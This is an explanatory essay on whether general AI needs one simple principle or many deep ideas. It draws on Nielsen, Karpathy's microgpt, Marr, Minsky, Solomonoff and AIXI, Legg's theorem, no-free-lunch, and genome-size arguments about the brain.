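# How many deep ideas general artificial intelligence may need, and what the evidence shows

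## What is being counted: deep ideas, program length and learned content

General artificial intelligence, or general AI, means a machine that can do all the mental tasks a human can. Researchers have argued since the early days of the field about how much theory such a machine needs. Some expect a single principle to be enough, just as gravitation explains the motion of planets, comets and tides. Others expect a handful of separate discoveries, or a very large number spread over generations. Many forecasts depend on the answer. General AI is far off if many discoveries are missing and each takes years, but money and hardware could be enough to build it if none is missing.

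In 2015, the physicist Michael Nielsen devoted an appendix of his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* to the question *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* The possible answers range from a program of a few pages to something like the mathematician Jack Schwartz's estimate that some of the developments under discussion in AI "may lie one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen recounts that Schwartz said this in the 1980s, when someone asked for his view after he had sat silent through an unruly debate between AI's proponents and sceptics. Nielsen calls him an outsider to the debate, but according to the University of St Andrews' biography *Jacob T. Schwartz*, he spent a year in the mid-1980s running the computing office of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and shifted its research away from AI.

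Nielsen thought that general AI would take "many, many deep ideas", and he inferred that deep learning, the technique his book teaches, was at least several decades away from it. He loosely defined a deep idea as "the kind of idea which is the basis for a rich field of enquiry". He gave two examples, the germ theory of disease and backpropagation (the procedure for training neural networks, explained below), and declined to be more precise. Because his definition depends on an idea's consequences, nobody can apply it with confidence until a field has had time to grow up around the idea. It is therefore easier to apply to past ideas than to the missing ones a forecaster wants to count.

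### How current systems learn

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Nielsen teaches the subject with networks that recognise handwritten digits. They have 784 input units, one for each pixel of a small square image, and ten output units, one for each digit. The weights determine how the input affects the output. They start out random, and training, rather than a programmer, adjusts them until the right output unit responds. Deep learning is this kind of training applied to networks with many layers of units. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are called the network's parameters.

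Training needs a measure of error, a single number called the loss. Gradient descent lowers the loss by calculating how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower it (the slope), moving all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeating. Backpropagation computes these slopes efficiently. It works backwards through the calculation from the loss, multiplying rates of change along each path and adding the results where paths meet. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives an example in *microgpt* (2026) that is small enough to check by hand. If the loss is a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, it equals 8. The slope with respect to a is b + 1, or 4, because a appears both in a × b and on its own, and the slope with respect to b is 2. Raising a by 0.001 therefore raises the loss by 0.004. A network with billions of parameters uses the same arithmetic, repeated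 many more times.

A large language model is a large neural network first trained to predict text. At each point in a document, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually follows. Karpathy's miniature version trains on 32,000 first names and has 27 tokens, the letters of the alphabet and a marker for where a name begins and ends. Random guessing gives each token a probability of one in 27, for a loss of about 3.3. After a thousand training steps the loss is about 2.37, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about one in eleven.

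Nearly all such models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Its distinctive part is attention, which compares the current token with earlier ones and draws information mainly from those that match best. Layers of attention alternate with layers that process each position separately. Developers then train the model further on curated conversations and by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Scaling means improving such a system by adding parameters, training data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations performed) without changing its design.

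### Ideas, length and content

When people call intelligence simple or complicated, they may mean the number of distinct ideas behind a system, the length of its learning algorithm, or the amount of content it holds after learning. These quantities can differ enormously for the same machine, and arguments about general AI often shift from one to another.

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. For example, the Python command `print("7"*10**6)` produces a million sevens in a row and has 16 characters, or 128 bits at eight bits a character. A million digits from a fair ten-sided die almost always need a much longer program. Each digit carries about 3.3 bits, and there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences, so for nearly every sequence no program is much shorter than one that contains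 all the digits, about 3.3 million bits.

A third case is the first million digits of π. They look like the output of the die and pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, yet a short program computes them. So behaviour that looks complicated is weak evidence that its shortest description is long. No general method exists for finding the shortest program. Writing a short program shows that the description length is at most the length of that program, but failing to find one does little to show that none exists.

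All three quantities can be read from Karpathy's miniature model. His program has 200 lines of Python, uses no outside libraries, and contains everything needed to train a small transformer and generate text with it. The learned content is 4,192 parameters. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.6 billion, and Karpathy puts current large models in the hundreds of billions. Two hundred billion parameters at 16 bits each come to 3.2 trillion bits. In principle, the learning algorithm need not be any longer for a model of that size, because the network's width and depth are each set on one short line, and increasing those numbers makes the network larger.

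Most of the learned content comes from the data rather than from the short program. Karpathy's file fixes the starting point of its random number generator, so anyone who runs it on the same names with the same version of Python should get the same 4,192 parameters. The description length of the trained network is therefore no more than that of the program and the list of names together. The same reasoning holds in principle for a commercial model, but its data is trillions of tokens of text, which account for almost all of the total. The 200 lines of code are compatible with the hundreds of billions of parameters because the code is the learning algorithm and the parameters hold what it learned. Nielsen draws a similar contrast for the brain, between the genome and the wiring that grows from it.

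The number of ideas also differs from the number of lines. In Karpathy's program, the backward pass of backpropagation, one of Nielsen's two examples of a deep idea, takes 14 lines. Loading and preparing the names also takes several lines but involves no deep idea. Line counts also depend on what the programmer chooses to include. Willison (2023), in *nanoGPT*, noted that an earlier program of Karpathy's trained medium-sized models in about 600 lines. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, described a later one that has around 8,000 lines because it covers every step needed to produce a working chatbot with a web interface. Even that figure leaves out the code of PyTorch, the large software library the program relies on.

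### How many ideas are in a language model?

Counting ideas would be easier if they came in standard sizes. A current language model shows how badly they don't.

At the coarsest level, there is one idea, which is to learn to predict at scale. Karpathy describes ChatGPT in nearly these terms, as the loop in his 200-line program (predict the next token, sample one, repeat), greatly enlarged and then trained to converse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017. He called it "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a name that suggests a single ingredient.

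Amodei's hypothesis, however, has seven items. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, lists compute, data, and the quality and distribution of the data among the seven things that he still thinks matter. Karpathy also lists seven things in his file: a dataset, a tokenizer that turns text into numbers, the machinery for backpropagation, the transformer, an optimiser that decides the size of each training step, a training loop, and a loop that generates text. Someone else might merge the two loops and count six. The totals match by coincidence, since Karpathy was listing the parts of a program and Amodei the things that decide how well training goes.

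Counting in finer detail gives several dozen ideas. Karpathy describes more than two dozen techniques that a commercial model adds to his miniature. Developers remove duplicate documents and balance the mixture of subjects. They merge frequent letter sequences into single tokens, encode word order differently, and replace some layers with sets of "expert" sub-networks. They do arithmetic at lower precision to save time, use measured scaling laws to divide a budget between model size and data, and apply reinforcement learning at the end. The seven original parts can also be divided further. The transformer alone contains attention, the addition of each layer's output to its input, and a rescaling step that keeps the numbers from becoming too large or too small. The optimiser combines a running average of recent slopes with a separate step size for every parameter. Forty would be a fair total,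 though a specialist could probably count twice as many.

Karpathy counts coarsely because, he argues, none of the additions changes the core algorithm and everything outside his file "is just efficiency". This is right as a description of the mathematics, but less convincing as an account of what people had to discover. A method that would need centuries of computing is no use to anyone who wants to build general AI, and Karpathy himself warns that wrong settings at full scale can waste millions of dollars. The ideas that made training practical belong in the count if the question is what it takes to build general AI, but they matter much less if the question is what intelligence is.

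Nielsen's criterion, that an idea must found a rich field, narrows the choice somewhat. Nielsen says backpropagation meets it. Reinforcement learning also does, since it was a field long before language models. Optimisation probably does too, because Karpathy says that at scale it "becomes its own discipline". A new way of encoding word order presumably does not. This suggests a number closer to seven than to forty. But Nielsen describes mature sciences as "fields within fields within fields", so what counts as a field can become narrower as a subject grows and specialists multiply.

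A number of ideas therefore means little on its own. Suppose someone claims ten ideas are still missing. That is more than all the ideas found so far if those are counted as seven parts, but a quarter as many if they are counted as forty techniques. The claim is useful only if the missing ideas are counted at the same level of detail as the ones already found.

### What counts as general

The number also depends on what counts as general artificial intelligence. Nielsen requires a computer's capabilities to match or exceed human thinking ability, and he treats his question as equivalent to asking for a simple algorithm that can think along essentially the same lines as the human brain. He adds that other forms of intelligence may go beyond human thought in some respects without containing all of it. A machine with that kind of intelligence could be extremely useful without meeting his definition.

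In October 2024, Amodei spoke of AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" and gave biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing as examples. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such forecasts, quotes him in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* as an example of hype. Amodei's definition is stricter than Nielsen's in the level of ability it requires, which is far above an ordinary person's. It may be looser in breadth, because "most relevant fields" allows gaps that matching the whole of human thinking would not.

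Such differences in definition can add or remove entire ideas from the count. In Karpathy's program, the parameters stop changing once training ends, whereas people keep learning for as long as they work. If general AI has to include continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after a system has gone into use, a design with fixed parameters lacks something, and supplying it might take a new idea or only more engineering. If the definition requires only expert answers to questions, continual learning isn't needed. From here on, general AI means the full range of human mental tasks, including continual learning. Where a source uses another definition, the difference matters to its result.

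### Nielsen's own position

Nielsen admits to a prejudice in favour of a simple algorithm for intelligence, mainly because the idea is optimistic. He argues that optimists try things, so a researcher who acts as though the algorithm exists will discover more than a pessimist whose beliefs are better justified. But he doubts that a program of up to a thousand lines, or an easily described neural network, will ever implement artificial intelligence. He still thinks the search is worthwhile, because it may teach people enough to write a longer program.

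Karpathy's 200-line program does not refute that guess, because it only generates plausible first names. But it shows that the guess needs a rule about whether to count data, since Nielsen set his limit only in lines of code. If a thousand-line program reached general AI after training on trillions of tokens, the algorithm would be short, but a complete description of the system would be extremely long.

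The claim that "many, many deep ideas" are needed also has less support than the phrase suggests. Nielsen makes it in the chapter where he arrives at "several decades", partly through an argument about how research fields divide, and he refers readers to the appendix for the evidence. There he reviews evidence from the genome, brain experiments and psychology, and finds none of it strong enough to settle whether a simple algorithm exists. He also finds the main argument for irreducible complexity unconvincing. He still sides with Schwartz that the key is a large number of simple, powerful ideas. This hunch deserves some weight because he knew the field well, but he did not derive the number from the evidence he reviewed.

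## Theoretical arguments for one simple principle and for many

Nielsen takes seriously the idea that a simple algorithm could produce intelligence, because other sciences have found short theories for very varied phenomena. His main example in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* is astronomy. Stars cross the sky in a regular way, while comets seem to appear at random, and in the 16th century it would have been rash to expect one set of principles to explain both. Newton's theory of gravitation later did, and it also explained the tides and the flight of a thrown stone. Mendeleev's periodic table brought order to the chemical substances, and a few rules of quantum mechanics explain the table. Natural selection accounts for the diversity of living things. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, adds an example from mathematics. Repeatedly squaring a number and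 adding a constant (z → z² + c) is enough to generate the endlessly detailed shapes called fractals.

Such cases refute the argument that thought is too varied to have a simple explanation. They are much weaker evidence that it has one, because Nielsen and Hutter chose them for their success. Failures are easy to find. Germ theory, Nielsen's example of a deep idea, explains infections, but diabetes, scurvy and cancer each needed a separate explanation, and medicine has no general theory of disease. Proteins, which are long chains that fold into definite shapes, are another example. The physics of their atoms can be stated briefly, but nobody has found a short rule for predicting the shape from the chain. DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best-known success at predicting the shapes, is a neural network trained on shapes that laboratories had already measured. Nobody has a complete list of the phenomena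 that scientists once hoped to unify, so the success rate is unknown.

A theory can explain something without showing how to build it. Natural selection explains why animals have livers, but someone who wanted to build a liver would learn almost nothing from Darwin, short of running evolution again. By contrast, an engineer who knows the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies involved can use the theory of gravitation to compute an orbit. The optimistic argument for one simple principle holds only if a theory of intelligence would be as usable as the theory of gravitation.

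### Clean theories and sets of processes

David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the two possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence* (Marr, 1977). He says a problem has a Type 1 theory when someone can state what a system computes, and why, separately from the procedure that computes it. His example is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The theory stays the same whether engineers carry it out with one of several algorithms or with lenses. A problem has only a Type 2 theory when many processes solve it by acting at once and their "interaction is its own simplest description", so any shorter summary leaves out something that matters. Marr thought of the two types as the ends of a spectrum.

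Marr's leading candidate for Type 2 was protein folding. Only a few of the forces on the chain are important at each moment, but those few are decisive, and a simplified theory has to leave some of them out. He suspected the same of figure-ground separation, in which vision separates an object from its background. This requires many facts about images, which derive from the way matter holds together, and Marr saw no reason why one theory should supply them all. English grammar might be a third case. Speakers have to express a many-sided thought as a single sequence of words, and the rules could be a collection of useful conventions for doing so.

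A neat theory can also predict well and still be wrong about the mechanism. The vision researcher Béla Julesz proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if they differ in simple statistics of single points and pairs of points. He later found textures that differ in this way but that people cannot tell apart. Marr replaced the idea with a messier set of grouping processes. He expected perception in general to involve similarly messy sets of processes, because evolution adds new modules as they become useful and needs only a roughly modular system to add them to.

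Finding a Type 1 theory for a problem shows that one exists, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none does, as with short programs. A large, clumsy program that works may hide a simple theory under its small practical decisions. So decades of failure in AI would not show that intelligence is of Type 2. Marr did not commit to one answer. He reported that many in the field expected at least one important principle for organising knowledge, and probably several, and he thought that even clean theories of vision relied on Type 2 parts.

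### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, came to reject the example of physicists who look for the simplest unifying idea. In the late 1960s he and Seymour Papert built a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand that copied structures made of children's blocks. According to Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003), it took hundreds of small programs, with names such as Move, See and Grasp, and no single method worked well. Vision alone, for instance, could rarely make out the shape of a block, so the robot also needed knowledge of which objects it was likely to meet. Minsky generalised from this experience and came to describe the mind as a society of "agents", each about as simple as one routine in a computer program.

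Minsky's best-known statement of the view is in *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. He asks what makes people intelligent and answers that "the trick is that there is no trick". He attributes the mind's abilities to its diversity, because when one method fails another can take over. In an interview for the Web of Stories archive, he applied the same reasoning to survival. He thought that animals have a collection of mechanisms, each of which helps in some situations, rather than a single survival instinct.

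The block-building robot shows only that one group, with the methods and computers of the 1960s, found no single method that worked. By Marr's reasoning, that leaves the main question open. Marr also held that a Type 2 theory must be shown to work, because it may have no other virtue. The society of mind has little support by that test, since Singh reports few attempts to implement much of it. Minsky had other grounds for his view, including the brain's hundreds of anatomically distinct regions.

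Nielsen replies that different parts may still share principles, as gravitation governs both planets and comets, and that neither Minsky nor anyone else has argued convincingly against this. He is right that variety among the parts doesn't rule out shared principles, but such principles could be too general to save much work. The liver and the eye both evolved by natural selection and use the same basic cellular machinery, but they have separate designs.

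Minsky's own text gives a better reason to doubt that his view implies many missing ideas. *Intelligence and Resourcefulness* lists eight kinds of diversity in the mind. Only two, the "instinctive" protominds and the leftovers from earlier animals, are plainly inherited. Others are plainly acquired, such as the many ways a person learns to reach each goal and the methods that come with language and culture. A mind could therefore contain an enormous number of methods and have acquired most of them through a much smaller learning algorithm. Minsky did not believe that the algorithm was small, but his list can't rule it out, because it describes only what a grown mind contains.

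### A general agent in one line

Mathematics offers the strongest argument that generality can be simple. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting any sequence that a program can generate. The rule at its centre, which appears in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) and similar works, gives every string of bits a probability before any data arrive:

`M(x) = Σ_{p: U(p) = x…} 2^(−ℓ(p))`

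Here x is the string observed so far, U is a universal machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), and p is a program whose output begins with x. ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Σ means "add up", and the curly brackets show which programs the sum includes. The sum leaves out any program that only adds unread bits to a shorter one, to avoid counting the same program twice. The weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of producing p by tossing a fair coin once for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight.

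Suppose that x is 0101010101, that a program of 20 bits prints 01 forever, and that one of 30 bits prints 01 five times and then only ones. Both fit the data, but the first has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the second. If these were the only candidates, the rule would give a probability of 1,024/1,025 that the next bit is 0. If it is 0, the second program no longer fits.

This mixture's total error can exceed that of any computable predictor by at most an amount set by that predictor's weight. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) measures error by log loss, which is also the loss used for language models. The probability that the mixture gives a sequence is a sum that includes each computable predictor's probability multiplied by its weight, so it is never lower than any one of those terms. Taking logarithms shows that if a predictor has weight 2^(−100), the mixture's total loss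 exceeds that predictor's by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence. Over a million predictions, that is an average of at most 0.0001 bits each.

Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action. His agent, AIXI, lives through numbered cycles. In each cycle it acts, then receives an observation and a reward, and it chooses its actions by this formula:

`a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_{q: U(q, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))`

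The current cycle is k and the last is m. The letter a stands for an action, r for a reward, and e for everything the agent receives in a cycle, which is the observation and the reward together. The letter q stands for a program that might be the agent's environment. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's weighting again. It adds the weights of all the programs that would answer the actions a_1 to a_m with exactly the given observations and rewards, which excludes programs that contradict the agent's past. The square brackets hold the total reward from now to the end. From the last cycle back to the current one, each Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the action with the highest average. Finally, "arg max" gives the best current action rather than the reward expected from it.

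Hutter calls this a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, and the quotation marks are his. Researchers in this tradition define *universal intelligence* as an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. No agent can score higher on this measure than AIXI, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper bound. The formula rests on several ideas, and Hutter names seven thinkers whose work he combined (Ockham, Epicurus, Turing, Bayes, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Bellman). But it fits on one line, which refutes the claim that general intelligence is too complicated even to define.

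No computer can run AIXI, however, because some programs run forever without producing their next output. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that no method can recognise all of them. A computer can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's action that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody can tell in general when it has settled. Planning would also take far too much computation. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses per cycle, a plan of only 100 cycles has 10²⁰⁰ branches. Hutter's version with limits on program length and running time still needed far too much computation to be usable. By 2012 a much looser approximation had learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker without being given the rules.

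Marr had pointed out years earlier that exhaustive search solves chess in principle, and that the interesting theory is about the shortcuts players use instead. AIXI is exhaustive search over possible worlds, so it shows that someone with unlimited computing would need few ideas, but not how many ideas the shortcuts require. Hutter's claim is also narrower than the dispute between Nielsen and Minsky, because he expects a model of human intelligence to be messy and only ideal rational behaviour to be simple.

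The choice of U also hides some complexity. A machine with many built-in routines makes some programs very short, much as PyTorch shortens programs that rely on it. The effect is a constant that doesn't grow with the data, but Sterkenburg notes that for any particular sequence, the ratio between the probabilities from two such machines can be anything. He also notes that for any working prediction method there is some universal machine, with suitable limits, for which the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. We therefore learn very little about a language model by calling it an approximation of Solomonoff induction.

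### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a predictor computers can run cannot, in the general case, be almost as short and almost as general. Here a predictor is a program that reads any finite string of bits, always finishes, and outputs a guess at the next bit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The result holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

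A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however long and random the beginning. It is harder for a simple predictor to learn every sequence up to a given complexity, because anyone who has the predictor can build a sequence that defeats it. They run the predictor on the empty string and write down the opposite of its guess. Then they repeatedly run it on the bits written so far and add the opposite of each new guess, continuing forever.

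Suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last bit it saw. The sequence built to defeat it starts with 1. The predictor now guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. It then guesses 0, so the third bit is 1. The resulting sequence, 101010…, is easy to continue, but the predictor gets every bit wrong. Guessing at random or giving probabilities doesn't help, because the next bit can always be the one the predictor considers less likely.

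This is a diagonal argument, a standard device in logic. Sterkenburg recounts that Hilary Putnam used one in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Legg added an account of the lengths. Write K for description length and p for the predictor. A program for the hostile sequence needs only a copy of p and a fixed number of bits, c, for the instructions to run it and flip each guess. The complexity of the hostile sequence is therefore at most K(p) + c. Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It cannot learn its own hostile sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. It follows that K(p) + c is greater than n, or

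`K(p) > n − c`

A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must itself be about a million bits long, but it doesn't need to be much longer. For complexity up to n bits, Legg constructs a predictor of at most n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits plus a constant. When n is a million, the logarithmic term is only 40 bits. He concludes that elegant and highly general theories of prediction "simply do not exist" if the method must be one a computer can carry out. Since an agent must predict its rewards to choose well, he extends the conclusion to reinforcement learning.

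Legg's theorem is about length in bits, and in his own construction almost none of those million bits describe ideas. His predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until enough of them have produced the next bit, then follows one that agrees with the data so far. Some programs never produce that bit, so the predictor needs a count at which to stop waiting. For this it stores the number of programs of up to n bits that go on producing output forever. That number takes up nearly all of the predictor's length, and no general procedure can work it out. The method itself takes a few sentences to explain.

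He also proved that in any consistent formal system rich enough to state such claims, once n passes some threshold, nobody can prove of any predictor that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The argument uses a program that searches all possible proofs for such a claim about n and prints the predictor it concerns. This program is short, because apart from a fixed part it contains only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of a predictor that needs at least n − c bits, which is a contradiction for large n. Legg estimates the threshold at around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of program text, for reasonable choices of system and machine.

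Legg infers that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That seems right for anyone who wants a guarantee. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prevent people from building such a predictor or finding one by trial and error, and engineers seldom have a proof of this kind for what they build.

### No free lunch, and the world as it is

In the 1990s David Wolpert published a second discouraging theorem about machine learning, known as the *no-free-lunch theorem*. He proved that if all possible worlds are equally likely, every learning method does equally well, on average, on cases it has not seen. For example, a learner might see the labels of nine out of ten mushrooms, each edible or poisonous, and have to guess the tenth. For every world in which the tenth is edible, there is another with the same first nine labels in which it is poisonous. Any rule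 for guessing the tenth is right in one and wrong in the other, so every rule scores 50% averaged over all the worlds. A method that does better than chance in some worlds must therefore do worse than chance in others.

The no free lunch theorem depends mainly on the assumption that all worlds are equally likely. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, so almost all the worlds in the average have no pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) uses neural networks to show that real datasets are highly compressible, since a network that predicts data well can also compress it. In Karpathy's miniature model, training reduces the bits needed to encode a name from 4.8 to about 3.4 per token, not counting the bits needed to store the model.

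Networks also seem to be biased toward functions that suit such data. Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose work Sterkenburg discusses, gave a network random weights and recorded which yes-or-no function it computed. Simple functions, meaning those that a standard compression method could shorten, came up exponentially more often.

Legg's worst cases are even further from ordinary data. Legg proved that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all n beyond some point. A sequence that requires a complex predictor must therefore exceed this limit infinitely often. At the 300th bit, the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If nature is computable, no process that people could observe for long would produce such a sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal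 Induction* (2011) holds that computable processes cover essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg treats this as an assumption that is hard to evaluate.

But the simple predictor, like AIXI, is a short method that needs an impossible amount of computing. After 300 bits, it runs about 2³⁰¹ programs for 2³⁰¹ steps each, or some 10¹⁸¹ steps for a single guess. A predictor with realistic computing limits can't predict everything well, because the hostile sequence, which flips each of its guesses, takes only slightly more computing to generate than the guesses themselves. Legg thought that a useful theory would have to limit the computing of both the predictor and the process it predicts, and also account for how fast the predictor learns. He called that a much more difficult problem, and his theorem doesn't address it.

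So any learner that people can build needs assumptions that suit its world, and the dispute is over how many. One short assumption, such as a preference for simple patterns, may be nearly enough. Sterkenburg is sceptical of explanations that rest on simplicity alone, because a preference for simplicity always depends on a particular way of measuring it, and someone still has to find out which data that measure suits. Marr's account of figure-ground separation points to a long list of assumptions, with separate pieces of knowledge about edges, surfaces and how matter holds together.

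A long list need not mean many deep ideas, though, because a system may learn the list. Legg's theorem already allows a predictor to learn any amount from the sequence it is predicting, and still requires it to have the n bits beforehand. But the theorem doesn't restrict where those bits come from. A trained language model with fixed weights is a predictor in Legg's sense, and nearly all of its complexity can come from its training text rather than from the program that people wrote. Text is unlikely to contain the kind of fact that Legg's construction needs, but it contains a great deal about edges, surfaces and people's habits.

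These theorems leave open the practical question of whether a short method can learn that content from the data and computing that people can afford. The builders of Cyc, a database of common-sense facts, tried to enter it by hand, while Richard Sutton argues in "The Bitter Lesson" for relying on general methods and more computing.

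## What genome size and evolution say about the brain's design

The human brain is the best evidence that a practical general learner is possible, because it learns from the experience of one lifetime. Most of what a person inherits is in DNA, whose length is known. If DNA holds much less information than it would take to describe the wiring of an adult brain, most of that wiring must come from general rules of growth and from learning. Nielsen and others have taken this as a sign that the brain's design is much simpler than the brain looks.

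### Nielsen's calculation

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen starts with the DNA that differs between humans and chimpanzees, because he guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie there. He puts the difference at 125 million of about 3 billion base pairs. Each base pair is one of four "letters", which takes two bits to specify, so the difference comes to 250 million bits. Nobody knows what share of this affects the brain, but he assumes half, or 125 million bits. English text carries only about one bit per letter, because so much of it is predictable, so the same information would fill 125 million letters of English. That is about 25 million words, or 30 times the length of the King James Bible. He writes that no single person might ever understand it all, but a group of specialists perhaps could.

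For the brain's wiring, Nielsen assumes 100 trillion connections, each described by ten numbers. At roughly 70 bits a number, the description needs 70 quadrillion bits, more than 500 million times the genetic figure. The choice of ten numbers is arbitrary, but even a single bit per connection would come to 100 trillion bits, or 800,000 times the genetic figure. The genome therefore can't contain a list of the connections. Nielsen infers that it specifies only the broad architecture and basic principles, and that these are enough for a child in a reasonable environment to grow up intelligent.

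### How different is chimpanzee DNA?

The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium published a draft of the chimpanzee genome on 1 September 2005, though Nielsen dates the sequencing of the entire genome to 2007. *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* reported about 35 million single-letter changes and 5 million insertions or deletions between the two species. According to *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes*, the insertions and deletions cover about 90 million base pairs, which together with the single-letter changes gives Nielsen's 125 million. Nearly complete sequences came only in 2025, when Yoo, Rhie and colleagues published *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*. They date the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, slightly earlier than Nielsen's 5 million.

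The measured difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes depends on the counting method, although it looks much larger in the newer genomes. The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025) explains this with a stretch of 60 letters in which one mutation has changed a letter and another has inserted nine. Counting mutations gives two differences in 60 positions, or 3.3%, while counting letters gives ten, or 16.7%. For the whole genome, counting mutations gives about 1.2%, and counting letters gives between 13.3% and 14.9%.

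With 14.9% of 3.1 billion base pairs, Nielsen's method would assign the brain about 460 million bits, nearly four times his figure. But by the same measure, two chimpanzees can differ by 8.8% and two gorillas by 13.8%. Gorillas all have much the same brain, so most differences of this kind can't have much to do with its design. Yoo and colleagues attribute part of the unmatched DNA to the difficulty of aligning repetitive stretches. Some of the large rearrangements may still matter. Why Evolution Is True's *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025) points out that duplicated DNA can give rise to new gene families and that insertions can change how existing genes are regulated.

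Nielsen's two bits per base pair also encode only the letter, not its position. When 35 million changes are scattered over 3 billion positions, locating each one takes about eight more bits. A full list of edits to turn the chimpanzee genome into the human one would need roughly 500 million bits, twice as many as he allowed.

The larger error makes the estimate too high, because most of the changes probably do nothing. Science News' *Chimps to People*, which reported on the 2005 draft, put the differences within protein-encoding and other functional DNA at no more than 3 million base pairs. If half of those affect the brain, Nielsen's method gives 3 million bits, or 600,000 English words, which is less than one King James Bible. Because these changes are sparser, specifying each location takes about 12 bits, which raises the total to about 21 million bits. Roughly half of all the differences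 arose on the chimpanzee's side of the split and so added nothing to the human brain. Geneticists have identified more functional DNA since 2005, so 3 million base pairs may be too few, but 125 million bits still looks like a considerable overestimate of the difference between the two brains.

### The whole genome

That figure leaves out the DNA that humans and chimpanzees share. Nielsen acknowledges that chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers and that the key to intelligence may lie in this shared DNA. A safer limit uses the whole human genome, which has about 3.1 billion base pairs. At two bits each, that is 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Nielsen's description of the brain's wiring is still about 11 million times longer.

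How much of the genome counts as functional depends on the definition of function. The ENCODE project counted DNA that shows biochemical activity and put it at 80.4% of the genome, but *Inferring Selective Constraint from Population Genomic Data Suggests Recent Regulatory Turnover* argues that much of this activity may make no difference to the organism. A stricter test is whether natural selection has preserved the DNA. Selection tends to remove mutations where a DNA letter matters, so that letter changes less than its neighbours over millions of years. By this test, *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* estimates that 253 million base pairs are functional. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* describes a more recent comparison of 240 mammals, which found some constraint on about 13% of the genome and strong constraint on 3.5%.

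| What is counted | Share of genome | Base pairs | Megabytes at two bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DNA | 100% | 3.1 billion | 775 |
| DNA with biochemical activity (ENCODE) | 80.4% | 2.5 billion | 623 |
| DNA under some constraint across mammals | 13% | 400 million | 100 |
| DNA under selection against insertions and deletions | 8.2% | 253 million | 63 |
| DNA under the strongest constraint across mammals | 3.5% | 101 million | 25 |
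| DNA that codes for proteins | 1% | 31 million | 8 |

A reasonable current estimate for the functional part of the genome is about 100 megabytes. This may be too low, because comparisons across mammals miss DNA that gained a function only recently, in the human line. It may also be too high, because many functional positions tolerate more than one letter and so carry less than two bits.

### What the limit covers

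Those 100 megabytes have to specify the whole body. The part for the brain specifies its regions and types of neuron, how neurons connect, how experience changes those connections, and innate drives such as hunger, fear and attachment. It also specifies how the brain controls breathing and body temperature, which a thinking machine doesn't need. The learning algorithm could be a small part of the total. The limit doesn't apply to what the brain learns.

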